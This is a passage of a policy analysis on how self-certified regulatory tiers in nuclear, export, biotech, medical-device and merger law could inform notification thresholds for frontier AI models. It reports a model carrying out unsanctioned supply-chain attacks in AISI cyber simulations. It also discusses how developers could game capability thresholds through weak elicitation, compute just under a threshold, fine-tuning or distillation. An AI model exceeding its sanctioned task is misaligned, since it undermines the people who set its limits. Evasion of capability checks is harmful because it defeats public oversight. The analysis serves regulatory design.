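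According to the NRC staff's *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation* (Dapas, Dean and Tracy, 2015), the cause was a design error. It made the flow of steam and water inside the generators harsher than the designers expected, and the flow made the tubes vibrate. Edison had failed to verify the design properly, which broke a separate NRC rule on quality control. But Edison doesn't seem to have kept the plans from officials, since an NRC inspection team found in 2012 that it had supplied all the information about the design changes that the regulations required.

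Edison proposed to restart Unit 2 at no more than 70% power and inspect the tubes again within 150 days. In May 2013 an NRC licensing board ruled that the agency's process for deciding on a restart amounted to amending the licence, which would have entitled the public to ask for a hearing. On 7 June Edison announced that it would close both reactors for good. (The NRC's commissioners later cancelled the board's ruling because the closure had made it moot.)

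Congress and campaign groups wanted to know how Edison could replace such large components without an amendment. NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014) examined the agency's part in this and made three main findings:

- The 2009 inspection missed opportunities to spot weaknesses in Edison's evaluation.
- The team that investigated the leak in 2012 didn't record an answer to the question of whether Edison had needed an amendment.
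- NRC staff didn't consistently review Edison's updates to its safety report on time.

The inspector general wrote that there was "no assurance" that the NRC had been right in 2009 to conclude that Edison needed no amendment, in a passage quoted in The Hill's *Nuke regulator faulted for California plant oversight*. A former regional official called the generators "basically unlicensable". Utility Dive reported that a former deputy administrator, possibly the same person, thought an amendment review might have exposed the flaw.

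The details show that the criteria leave much to the operator's judgement. The replacement changed at least 14 of the calculation methods listed in one part of the safety report, and Edison's screening mentioned none of them. Edison also switched engineering programs and treated the switch as an adjustment to its existing method. The NRC's experts thought Edison should have treated it as a new method and asked whether the agency had approved it for that use. Other NRC staff disagreed. The agency called the mistake minor because there was no reasonable likelihood that the switch would ever have needed approval.

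Dapas and colleagues defended 10 CFR 50.59. They argued that the rule determines who reviews a change, not whether the design is sound, and that Edison could not have weighed an error it hadn't noticed. They proposed clearer guidance and more training for inspectors, but no change to the rule and no extra inspection hours.

They are right that an operator can't apply any criteria to a flaw it doesn't know about. But an amendment review might still have found the flaw, because NRC engineers would have examined the design again with no stake in Edison's schedule. The former officials' opinions are weak evidence that it would have, because they formed them after the generators had failed. A review would probably have made the error more likely to be found, but it could also have missed it, as Mitsubishi and Edison both had.

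The public also suspected that Edison had designed the generators to avoid needing an amendment. The NRC staff considered this in general terms and saw nothing wrong with it, and the endorsed guidance lists redesigning a change "so that it may proceed without prior NRC approval" as an option. The staff reasoned that a change that meets none of the criteria is safe enough. This is fair if the operator has applied the criteria correctly, but at San Onofre the operator relied on a faulty calculation. An AI developer's certificate has the same weakness if its testers don't know how to bring out what the model can do.

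### Encryption exports

An American company that wants to export a product usually uses a government list to classify it and decides whether it needs a licence. If it is unsure, it can ask the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for an official classification. For encryption, which has both military and civilian uses, BIS has built something close to tiered notification. Its *Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)* sets out an exception that lets companies export most encryption products without a licence, on conditions that depend on the product.

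Less sensitive products are in the self-classified tier. The exporter decides that a product belongs there, ships it at once, and for many products sends BIS a report by 1 February the following year. The report is a spreadsheet in a fixed format, and each product has to be listed only once. An exporter can instead ask BIS to classify a product. BIS's *License Exception ENC* explains that a product BIS has classified doesn't have to go in the yearly report.

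For more sensitive products, the exporter must send BIS a classification request with answers to a technical questionnaire, then wait 30 days before shipping to much of the world. It can ship most of these products to customers in listed countries, mostly allies, as soon as it files the request. The reviewers include an official at Fort Meade, where the NSA has its headquarters. Exporters can read the rules that determine a product's tier, unlike the developers whose models the NSA now tests. De Mooy wants the exporters' arrangement for AI.

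If BIS hasn't objected after 30 days, the exporter can ship the product. But BIS can put a request on "hold without action" if it needs more information or for any other reason necessary to classify the product accurately. Days on hold don't count toward the 30, and the rule sets no maximum length for a hold. After the 30 days, BIS can still demand technical details and suspend the exporter's permission if the exporter doesn't provide them within 14 days.

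Pausing the clock is a useful compromise between the two default outcomes. It would address much of Khan's objection to automatic release when CAISI is too busy, although somebody would still have to open the file in time to pause the clock. Developers would lose some of the certainty a deadline is supposed to give, so an AI law should probably limit how long a pause can last and require written reasons for it.

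Under BIS rules, an exporter also needs a new classification if an update changes how a product's encryption works or a technical feature that affects its tier. Ordinary patches and upgrades don't require one. If the only change is a longer key, the exporter sends a short certification before shipping. This works because engineers usually know whether an update changes the encryption, but further training can unintentionally change an AI model's abilities.

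The exception also lets an American company give encryption products to its foreign subsidiaries and foreign employees for internal use without any review. AI rules that start at release have the same gap, since they don't cover a model while it is used only inside the company.

Officials have trusted self-classification enough to extend it. Until 2010, most mass-market encryption products had to wait 30 days for a technical review. BIS then let exporters ship those and other less sensitive products after a simple registration, and kept the wait for only a few categories. It later dropped the registration too. The extension is weak evidence that exporters classify their products correctly, because industry had pressed for lighter rules for years and the rule doesn't require BIS to publish how often it finds mistakes.

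### Gene-edited plants

The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) oversees genetically engineered plants that might harm other plants. In May 2020 its Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) changed the rules so that developers no longer needed its agreement for plants with certain small changes to their DNA. According to APHIS's *Movement of Certain Genetically Engineered Organisms* (2020), conventional breeders could have produced the same changes, and their plants had a long record of safe use. The main exemptions covered a plant with any one of these changes:

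- a cut at a chosen place in its DNA, which the plant's own cells had repaired without a template;
- a swap of a single "letter" of DNA, called a base pair;
- a gene, or a version of a gene, already known in plants it could breed with.

A developer could decide for itself that its plant was exempt, in which case it did not have to file anything. It could also ask APHIS to confirm the exemption. APHIS's *Guidance for Requesting a Confirmation of Exemption from Regulation under 7 CFR* (2020) stressed that asking was "not mandatory" and said the agency would generally answer within 120 days. The agency published the requests and its replies. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond noted that the agency could still take action against a developer that wrongly decided its plant was exempt.

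The Congressional Research Service's *USDA's Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology* (2026) reports that some reviews under the new process took about 41 days on average, and that small and medium-sized companies made up a substantial share of applicants. The 41-day average probably refers to confirmations. Plants that weren't exempt needed a fuller review, which took an average of 233 days in fiscal year 2024, down from 378 the year before, according to APHIS's *FY2024 Data Snapshot* (2024).

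By late 2024 at least 99 new plants had been exempted. That figure presumably counts only plants whose developers had asked, because a developer that decided alone didn't have to tell anyone. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, complained that most engineered plants would now escape any oversight. Grain traders also worried about transparency and feared that the rule could disrupt trade.

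Farm and environmental groups sued, and on 2 December 2024 a federal judge struck down the rule. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Summary Judgment* (2024) found two faults in APHIS's reasoning. First, APHIS had said for more than a decade that its rules for engineered plants should cover the risk of creating harmful weeds, then left that risk out without addressing its earlier reasons. Second, it had supported the exemptions based on conventional breeding with a 1989 study that called the risks of such breeding manageable, but ignored a 2002 National Academy of Sciences study, which concluded that it was "not scientifically justified" to assume that all conventionally bred crops had acceptable risks.

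The judge allowed another exemption, for plants whose traits worked the same way as ones APHIS had already reviewed. For that exemption, the agency had acknowledged the contrary evidence and drawn on 30 years of reviews to explain why it disagreed. He therefore objected only to exemptions that the agency hadn't properly justified.

The groups had also argued that letting developers decide on their own exemptions unconstitutionally gave government power to private parties. They didn't oppose the government's request for judgment on that claim, so the government won on it without the judge analysing the argument. Someone could use the same argument to challenge self-certification in any field, including under an AI law.

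The judge cancelled the rule only from that day on, because undoing four years of plantings would have been "an invitation to chaos". USDA went back to its older rules, which let developers ask "Am I regulated?" The answer depends largely on whether they made the plant using material from a plant pest, such as a bacterium that infects crops. In May, USDA asked in its *Request for Information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026) whether to replace this system as well. If an AI agency creates a self-certified tier by regulation, a court could remove it just as suddenly. A tier written into law would be safer, since judges can't strike down a statute merely because Congress ignored a study.

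### What makes companies ask

| | If the company decides alone | If it goes to the regulator | If the regulator doesn't answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plant changes | It writes an evaluation and reports a summary within 24 months | It applies for an amendment, with public notice and perhaps a hearing | The change stays blocked |
| Less sensitive encryption | It exports at once and, for many products, reports yearly | It gets an official classification | It can still classify the product itself |
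| More sensitive encryption | Not an option for most exports | It files technical details and often waits 30 days | It can export after 30 days, unless BIS has paused the clock |
| Modified plants, 2020 to 2024 | It had nothing to file | It got a public letter, generally within 120 days | It could still rely on its own judgement |

Companies have the most reason to decide alone when asking is slow and public. If it had asked, Edison would have faced a long review and possibly a hearing with its opponents, so it had a strong incentive to conclude that the eight criteria didn't apply. Plant developers could get an answer in weeks, but the agency published the letters, and some developers may not have wanted competitors to know what they were growing.

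A company is more likely to ask if the answer is worth having. A confirmation letter probably helped a small plant developer reassure investors and foreign buyers, who had no reason to trust the developer's own judgement. APHIS's *Court Vacatur of 2020 Biotechnology Regulations* also states that confirmations issued before the court ruling remain valid, but does not say the same of decisions that developers made alone. Anthropic got no such protection from consulting officials about Fable 5. A regulator that wants AI developers to consult it when they are unsure could promise that its answer will remain valid unless specified new evidence appears.

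None of the three systems requires a company to ask the regulator because it is unsure. An unsure nuclear operator uses its own judgement, and plant developers could choose whether to ask, as companies can under South Korea's AI law and with American food ingredients. BIS requires exporters to file for listed types of product, whether or not they have doubts. The compulsory borderline tier in tiered notification would therefore be new compared with these systems. A regulator could make the tier more like BIS's system by listing which models it covers, such as all those that score between 40 and 60, so that a developer couldn't avoid asking by declaring itself confident.

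### How exact the criteria are

A good test of a criterion is whether two engineers who examined the same product separately would put it in the same tier. Many of the encryption criteria pass easily. For example, equipment for large networks is in the sensitive group if its keys are longer than 80 bits and it encrypts at least 250 megabits per second across the network. Two engineers could measure both and agree. (Many home internet connections are now faster than that, so regulators have to keep such numbers up to date, as they do with compute thresholds.)

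The plant criteria were nearly as exact, because a laboratory can read a plant's DNA and count the changes. But the number of changes is a poor measure of danger. Changing one DNA letter can make some plants resistant to a weedkiller, which matters if the plant already tends to spread. Part of the judge's objection was that APHIS had drawn a clear line without showing that everything it exempted was acceptably safe. A regulator could make the same mistake with AI by choosing a benchmark because it is easy to score.

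The nuclear criteria are much less exact. "More than a minimal increase" is open to interpretation, and NRC staff couldn't agree on how to treat Edison's change of software. But the criteria have one advantage over AI thresholds, because the operator compares each change with a detailed safety report that the NRC has already relied on. Nobody can observe Google DeepMind's baseline for biology, which is a world without generative AI. An AI regulator could borrow the nuclear approach for updates by requiring Larkspur to maintain a safety report on Heron and record whether each new version makes any harm covered in the report more likely or makes a new kind of harm possible.

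The encryption rules also include a category that resembles an AI capability: tools that can penetrate networks and are "capable of attacking, denying, disrupting or otherwise impairing" them. The definition has no numerical threshold, and two engineers could easily disagree about a tool that finds weaknesses but doesn't exploit them. BIS doesn't let exporters classify such tools themselves. The tools are among the products for which exporters must submit a request and, for many customers, wait 30 days. If AI regulators did the same, developers could certify a model themselves only if the category had an exact test or the model was far below the threshold. Many of the strongest models would have to go to the regulator.

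## Clearance by comparison with an earlier product

Nuclear operators compare a change to their plant with a safety report that the NRC has already relied on. American medical device makers can go further and bring a whole new product to market by comparing it with one already on sale. If the FDA agrees that the two are close enough, the company can usually start selling without a clinical trial. An AI regulator could clear the hypothetical update Heron 1.1 in the same way. The EU's Code of Practice already lets developers skip some work on a model that resembles an older one.

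### How the 510(k) route works

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Most Class I devices, such as bandages, need no review before sale. Class II devices, such as powered wheelchairs and most infusion pumps, usually need FDA clearance. Class III devices, such as pacemakers and artificial heart valves, generally need full approval, for which the maker must show that the device itself is safe and effective.

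Clearance is usually called "510(k)", after the section of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act that it comes from. The maker names an earlier device, called the predicate, and the FDA decides whether the new device is "substantially equivalent" to it. Both must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the difference must not raise new kinds of questions about safety or effectiveness, and the maker must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The evidence usually comes from laboratory tests rather than from patients. The filing is officially a "premarket notification", but it is clearance in the first section's terms because the device stays off the market until the FDA agrees.

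Clearance also takes much less work than approval. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court noted that the FDA spent an average of 20 hours on a 510(k) review and 1,200 on an approval.

The route's main weakness goes back to 1976, when Congress first set up this system of classes and reviews. Devices already on sale could stay there, and it would have been unfair to make a competitor run trials before selling nearly the same thing. Congress therefore let new devices in by comparison with old ones that the FDA had never examined. Once the FDA clears a device, the next maker can use it as a predicate in turn. (A moderate-risk device that resembles nothing on the market can get a "De Novo" review, in which the FDA judges it on its own merits. A chain that starts there at least starts from something officials have examined.)

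Small differences can add up along a chain of comparisons. Suppose each new hip implant lasts 2% less time than the earlier one it was compared with, which is too small a difference for the tests to detect. After 20 generations, the implant lasts about a third less time than the original, though no reviewer has seen a decline.

### The hip with 95 ancestors

In 2005 DePuy, a Johnson & Johnson company, began selling the ASR XL hip implant in the United States. Its ball and socket were both metal, while most implants had a plastic lining between them. As the metal parts rubbed together, they shed cobalt and chromium, which could damage the muscle and bone around the joint. DePuy had not tested the implant in a clinical trial before the FDA cleared it.

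*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced the implant's predicates, the predicates of those predicates, and so on, and found 95 different devices. Makers can claim equivalence to parts of earlier devices as well as to whole ones, so a new implant may combine features that nobody has used together. According to a passage from the article, quoted on an orthopaedic surgery blog in 2018, many predicates have never had a safety assessment, and surgeons have stopped using some of them because of poor results. Aviation regulators relied on a similar comparison when they certified the 737 MAX as a variant of an aircraft from the 1960s.

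DePuy recalled the ASR XL and a related implant in August 2010, after surgeons had put about 93,000 of them into patients around the world. Data from a British registry showed that about 13% of ASR XL patients needed another operation within five years. In May 2011 the FDA ordered makers of all metal-on-metal hips to study how their implants performed in patients, as Pew Charitable Trusts' *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (2012) describes. The FDA began requiring full approval for such hips in 2016.

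The approval process might also have missed the problem. Redberg told UCSF (2013) that even approved devices have not always been through randomised trials, and a one-year trial could easily miss a joint that fails in its fourth year. But to get approval, DePuy would at least have had to produce evidence about this hip.

Transvaginal mesh, which surgeons used to support sagging pelvic organs, has a similar history. Boston Scientific withdrew an early product, the ProteGen sling, in 1999 after reports of injuries, but the FDA had already cleared a newer product by comparison with it, and went on to clear others by comparison with that one. Thousands of women later reported pain, bleeding and mesh that had cut through tissue. The FDA moved mesh for pelvic organ prolapse into Class III in 2016 and ordered the remaining makers to stop selling it in 2019.

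### Predicates that companies have recalled

The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, to review the whole route. The institute's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) concluded that 510(k) could not reliably screen devices for safety and effectiveness, because the law behind it requires only a judgment of equivalence. The institute thought the route could not be fixed and recommended replacing it. It also complained that the data were too poor to tell whether cleared devices were generally unsafe. The FDA kept the route, and most devices that need FDA review still go through it.

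The rules let a maker use a recalled device as a predicate, which Fierce Biotech's *A loophole in the FDA 510(k) clearance program grows family trees* calls a loophole. The law excludes a predicate only if the FDA removed it from the market or a court found it illegal, and companies start most recalls themselves. Allowing recalled predicates can be reasonable, because a recall can mean a software patch or a new warning, after which the device may be fine.

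Kadakia and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, examined 156 cleared devices that had Class I recalls between 2017 and 2021. (A Class I recall is the most serious kind, for devices likely to cause serious harm or death, and is unrelated to the Class I device category.) Of the 127 devices whose predicates the researchers could identify, 56 (44%) had a predicate with a Class I recall of its own. Makers had used 104 of the 156 devices as predicates for 265 newer ones. For 50 of those 104, at least one of the newer devices also had a Class I recall.

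To see whether this was unusual, Kadakia and colleagues compared the descendants of recalled predicates with a matched group. The descendants were 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4). The study can't prove that makers copied the faults, because some types of device are more prone to serious recalls than others. A ventilator is more likely to have one than a scalpel, and its predicate will be another ventilator. Matching should remove some of that effect, but maybe not all. Even so, an official who sees a recalled predicate in a filing has good reason to examine the new device more closely.

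A broader study led by Alexander Everhart, summarised by the University of Minnesota, covered more than 35,000 devices cleared between 2003 and 2018. Makers recalled about 11% of them, for reasons that ranged from trivial to deadly. A device that cited three or more predicates with ongoing recalls was about 81% more likely to be recalled than one that cited none. Devices with newer predicates also had more recalls, which counts against proposals to ban old predicates. Faults in a device that has been on sale for 15 years have had more time to emerge than faults in a recently cleared one.

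An industry expert told Schmitt (*Expert*, 2023) that the two studies should be a "shot across the bow" for manufacturers. In September 2023, the FDA published draft guidance advising manufacturers to avoid predicates with unresolved safety problems or design-related recalls. The advice was not binding, so a manufacturer could still use a recalled device as its predicate if that was the best match.

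### AI devices and their recalls

Nearly all medical devices that contain AI, such as software that looks for tumours in scans, were cleared through 510(k). Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins University and colleagues found that devices were more likely to be recalled if their makers had not tested them prospectively, meaning on new patients as they arrived rather than on stored records. The study, reported in Radiology Business' *AI-enabled devices lacking validation data prior to FDA clearance*, covered 950 devices, 60 of which had been recalled a total of 182 times. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, which suggests that better testing beforehand could have caught some of the faults.

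Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023) mapped the predicates of AI devices cleared between 2019 and 2021 and found that more than a third had an immediate predicate with no AI in it. In radiology, a device's task sometimes changed substantially along the chain of predicates. A program that measures a shape on a scan and one that decides whether the shape is dangerous may both count as image-analysis software, but they can fail in very different ways.

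### When a changed device needs a new filing

A maker that changes a cleared device decides for itself whether it needs a new clearance. FDA rules require one if the change could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or if it is a major change to the intended use. FDA guidance from 2017 provides flowcharts for this decision. If the maker concludes that it doesn't need a new clearance, it sends the FDA nothing and keeps its reasons on file, where an inspector might read them years later.

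A particularly useful rule in the guidance is that the maker should compare the changed device with the version the FDA last cleared, not with the version it sold most recently. A company that has made ten small changes since clearance therefore has to consider their combined effect.

Olympus made this kind of decision about a duodenoscope, a flexible instrument that doctors pass down a patient's throat to treat the bile ducts. It decided that a redesign with a sealed channel needed no new clearance, and began selling the new version in 2010. The FDA disagreed when it found out, and in 2014 it asked for a filing, but Olympus kept selling the scope in the meantime. A 2016 US Senate report linked sealed-channel scopes from Olympus and two competitors to at least 250 infections with drug-resistant bacteria worldwide. Older scopes had spread infections too, so an earlier review might not have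 prevented these, but it would have given officials a reason to ask how hospitals were supposed to clean the new design.

Since the end of 2022, makers have also been able to agree on changes with the FDA in advance through a "predetermined change control plan". The plan lists the changes the maker expects to make, how it will test each one, and what could go wrong. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without filing again. This suits AI software, which companies often want to retrain on new data. Anyone who uses such a device as a predicate must compare the new product with the version that existed before the planned changes, which limits chains of comparisons.

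Larkspur, Heron's developer, could file a plan to retrain Heron every month on recent documents, repeat all the capability tests, and consult the regulator if any score rose by more than two points. Such a plan would work for routine maintenance but not for a training run intended to make Heron better at everything, because Larkspur could not list in advance the abilities that might appear.

### The case for 510(k)

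Most cleared devices are never recalled, and stricter review doesn't guarantee a better record. Craven (2026) reports in *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* that more than a third of the high-risk therapeutic devices the FDA approved over the past decade later had serious recalls. Comparing these devices with cleared ones is unfair to the approval process, because approved devices are the most dangerous to begin with. But the researchers found no major characteristics that consistently predicted which approved devices would have serious recalls, and they called for closer monitoring after sale.

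The economist Parker Rogers provides stronger evidence in *Regulating the Innovators*. The FDA sometimes moves a whole type of device to a lower class, from III to II or from II to I. Rogers compared these types with others whose rules had not changed. After a type moved down, companies produced more and better new technology, with the largest gains among small and inexperienced firms. More companies entered the market, and the prices of procedures that used the devices fell. Rates of death and serious injury from defective devices did not measurably rise, and for some types adverse events became significantly less common.

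Rogers attributes this to companies having more to fear from lawsuits. Federal law shields the maker of an approved device from many claims under state law, but gives the maker of a cleared device much less protection. A company that moves from approval to clearance therefore has more reason to be careful, even though it loses an official review.

The study seriously challenges the assumption that more review means more safety. It is a weaker guide to frontier AI, because the FDA chooses which types to move and tends to choose those it understands from years of use. The study supports relaxing the rules for a familiar product, but nobody has years of experience with a model that can break into hardened networks, and the courts have barely begun to decide when an AI developer is liable.

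### "Similarly safe or safer" models

The EU's version of a predicate is the "safe reference model", described in an appendix to the safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. A model can qualify if its developer has completed the full risk assessment, judged the risks acceptable and sent the AI Office its model report, or if it was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025. Either way, the developer must know the model well, which the Code assumes for a company's own models, and must have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable.

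The developer then compares a new model with the reference model, one risk at a time. The new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a risk such as cyberattack if:

- the developer foresees no materially different way in which it could cause harm;
- it scores no higher on quick, up-to-date benchmarks, apart from minor gains that add no material risk;
- it has no known difference, for example in its abilities or safeguards, that could be expected to raise the risk materially.

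The developer must leave a wide enough margin for errors in measurement. In return, according to the full text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, it doesn't have to get independent evaluators to test the model for that risk before release or give them free access afterwards. It must still send the AI Office a model report justifying the comparison.

The clause makes sense for a family of models. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, uses the example of training Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If the developer puts similar safeguards on all three and can show that Opus, the largest, is safe, it has little left to do for the other two, because the smaller models can probably do almost nothing dangerous that Opus can't.

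| | FDA's 510(k) | The EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| What can serve as the earlier product | Almost any device legally on sale, including one cleared by comparison | A fully assessed model, or one on sale before July 2025 |
| Who decides that the new product is close enough | The FDA | The developer, which must explain why |
| Can one comparison build on another? | Yes, without limit | Probably not |
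| What happens if the earlier product proves unsafe | Later clearances usually stand | The developer has six months to find another reference model or do the skipped work |

The Code accepts models from before July 2025 as points of comparison, which repeats part of the 1976 arrangement for medical devices. This should do less harm than it did with hip implants, because a new model can't score materially higher than the earlier one and still qualify. The chapter's chairs named OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro among the most advanced models of that time, and few new frontier models would score that low.

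The Code also seems to prevent long chains of comparisons. A model that skipped part of the assessment because it resembled another has not completed the full process, so it should not qualify as a reference model. But the Code isn't explicit about this, and a developer could argue that its model did complete the process because the process allows the exemption. The AI Office should settle the point before a developer relies on that argument.

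The bigger weakness is that, as with the rest of the Code, no official has to agree.

### From Sol to Astra

GPT-6 Astra followed GPT-5.6 Sol by only eight weeks. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested both models, with their cyber safeguards off, on Zero Energy, the hardest of its cyber ranges (simulated company networks for models to attack). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that Sol failed every attempt, while Astra succeeded in every run that finished. Astra had 11 finished runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

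The network had strong security controls, and nobody had deliberately planted a way in. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected it "to hold for a lot longer". A real break-in could be harder, because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

Other tests make the change look more gradual. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that Sol solved 34 of 226 challenges based on real systems and Astra solved 86. The two results are compatible because a break-in takes many steps and one failure can end it. If an attack has 15 steps, a model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time will complete it about 4% of the time, while one that succeeds at each step 97% of the time will complete it 63% of the time. A moderate rise on a benchmark of separate tasks can therefore correspond to a much larger rise in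 a model's ability to complete a whole attack.

If OpenAI had applied the Code's clause honestly, it could not have called Astra similar to Sol for cyber risk, because Astra's benchmark score was more than double Sol's and OpenAI itself had rated Astra a level higher.

A test like the FDA's would have been easier to pass. Both models are general-purpose assistants, so they have the same intended use, and OpenAI could have argued that Astra was at least as safe as Sol. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol only 59%, so about a fifth as many got through. OpenAI also found Astra better at staying within the limits of its assigned task. In AISI's simulations, though, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it depends on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Each jailbreak that worked on Astra would also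 give an attacker far more hacking ability than one that worked on Sol. A rule that requires only that a product be as safe overall as an earlier one lets better safeguards offset greater abilities, even though the safeguards may not last.

GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in November, is a harder case. It beat Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs, matching GPT-6 Astra's success rate. But its median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore make about two and a half times as many attempts. Success rates don't show improvements like this when both models always pass or both always fail. Sol's score of zero on Zero Energy, for example, would look the same as a much weaker model's.

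### Which limits on predicates would help

The most valuable limit would be to compare every update directly with a model that outsiders have fully examined. Suppose the regulator let Larkspur skip a review whenever a version scored within three points of the one before. Heron scored 15 in automated AI research. If each update added three points, version 1.9 would score 42, inside the borderline zone, without any update triggering a review. If Larkspur had to compare each version with Heron itself, version 1.2 would be six points higher and need a review. The regulator should also keep applying the ordinary thresholds, so that a score of 42 leads to a consultation even if every update was small.

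Larkspur would have to test both models in the same way, with their safeguards off. AISI has shown that raising the limit on how much computation a model may use during a test changes its measured ability. If Larkspur tested Heron with a high limit in March and Heron 1.1 with a low one in July, the two could look equally capable even if Heron 1.1 were stronger. Testers should run the models side by side with the same tools and computation limit, on tasks that neither model always passes or always fails. They should record time and cost as well as success.

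A reference model that turns out to be dangerous should lose its reference status quickly. Six months is too long, since OpenAI went from Sol to GPT-6.2 Astra in less than five. The regulator could require developers to recheck the models that relied on it for clearance within weeks, starting with the most widely used. It would need a register of which models had relied on which, similar to the family tree that Ardaugh and colleagues had to reconstruct for the hip implant.

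An age limit on reference models would probably do harm. If a new model must not score higher than its reference model, an older reference model sets a stricter standard, and banning old ones would push developers towards the most permissive comparison available. It makes more sense to put an expiry date on the test results, because elicitation keeps improving.

Developers should also have to use the same reference model for every risk. Because the Code treats each risk separately, a developer could compare a new model with one predecessor for biology and another for cyber, much as device makers can claim equivalence to parts of different products. A new model that matches one predecessor in biology and another in cyber could still be the first to combine those abilities.

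The comparison should also cover how the developer releases the model. If officials cleared Heron for use on Larkspur's own servers, that clearance should not cover publishing the weights of Heron 1.1, even if the two models' scores are identical.

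## Can category boundaries be gamed?

If Larkspur, the hypothetical developer, could lower Heron's biology score from 46 to 39, it would avoid a 30-day consultation. It might do this without reporting any false numbers, by changing the model, the test or the meaning of a word in the rules. No AI regulator has enforced capability thresholds for long enough to show how often developers would try this, so the best evidence comes from company mergers, which the US government has sorted by size since the 1970s.

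### What companies did under a merger threshold

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies that plan to merge must notify the federal antitrust agencies and then wait, usually for up to 30 days. Small deals are exempt, and in 2001 Congress raised the main size threshold from $15 million to $50 million. A $30 million merger that harmed competition was still illegal, but the companies no longer had to report it in advance.

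Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, used the change as a natural experiment, with more than 57,000 mergers from 1994 to 2011. The study compares mergers between competitors with other mergers, before and after 2001, and does so separately for the newly exempt deals and for larger ones that always needed a notice:

effect = (rise in competitor mergers − rise in other mergers, among newly exempt deals) − (the same difference among larger deals).

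The subtraction inside the first bracket removes booms and slumps that affected all small deals. Subtracting the second bracket removes any general trend towards buying competitors. This leaves about 324 extra mergers between competitors each year. Investigations of newly exempt deals fell almost to zero. *Stealth consolidation under weakened antitrust laws* (American Economic Association, 2019) reports that the change concentrated more than $50 billion of US output over ten years.

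Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, accepted that the exemption led to more mergers, but not that they did harm. The study Stapp was discussing counted two companies as competitors if they shared an industry code, and those codes are often far broader than real markets. Some companies may also have merged because it now took less paperwork. These were fair objections, and Wollmann's later study, *How to Get Away with Merger*, answers them for one industry. It examined about 4,000 changes of ownership at US dialysis clinics. When a deal would have left a local market highly concentrated, officials forced a sale of clinics in nearly 90% of cases if they had received a notice, and almost never if the deal was exempt. After exempt deals that greatly concentrated a market, patients' survival rate fell by two percentage points, from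 86%.

Other companies adjusted their deals to fit under the threshold. John Kepler, Vic Naiker and Christopher Stewart studied US deals from 2001 to 2019 and found an abnormal number priced just below it (*Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021). The cluster moved with the threshold each year and did not appear in hotels and real estate, where deals of any size are exempt. These checks are important because prices cluster even without a threshold. Wollmann's *Online Appendix to "Stealth Consolidation"* (2018) counts 293 deals at exactly $50 million and no more than ten in any of the narrow price bands around it.

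Companies seem to have used contract terms to keep deals under the notification threshold. Deals just under it more often included later payments that depended on results, which leave room to argue about the deal's value, and more often kept the seller's chief executive on. The law expressly forbids companies to adjust a deal's value to avoid notification, but the penalties, which the appendix assumed would be very large, evidently didn't deter everyone.

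Companies also became more secretive. In *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*, Wollmann found that by 2011 deals with undisclosed prices had grown nearly 50% relative to deals with published prices. Officials can still challenge an exempt merger if they learn about it, so publicity is a risk. But avoiding notification doesn't explain every change in the merger market. *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty* associates the same reform with a shift towards larger deals and towards deals within one industry.

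Tiered notification should be harder to evade than the merger rule in one respect. A regulator would receive a certificate even for a model in the lowest tier, whereas officials received no notice of a $49 million merger. That advantage disappears if only developers above a compute threshold have to file.

### Staying under a compute threshold

A developer gives up very little by training just below a compute threshold instead of at it. Under a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted in 2022, a model's reducible error, the part of its prediction error that more training can remove, shrinks with roughly the 0.15 power of compute. Stopping at 9 × 10^24 operations instead of 10^25 would therefore make the reducible error about 1.6% larger, a difference few users would notice. Larkspur had planned to use 3 × 10^25 operations for Heron, and cutting that to 9 × 10^24 would make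 the reducible error about 20% larger, which is a substantial loss. The temptation is therefore strongest for developers whose plans are close to the threshold, which the leading companies passed years ago.

The developer can then recover the lost ability by improving the finished model, for example by fine-tuning it or giving it tools. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues reviewed such techniques and found that most improved benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. With one of these techniques, the model trained on 9 × 10^24 operations could perform like one trained on 4.5 × 10^25.

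Distillation, training a small model to imitate a large one, saves even more. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned a model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its much larger R1 model. The small model solved 72.6% of the problems in a hard mathematics contest. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by trial and error, without R1's examples, solved 47%.

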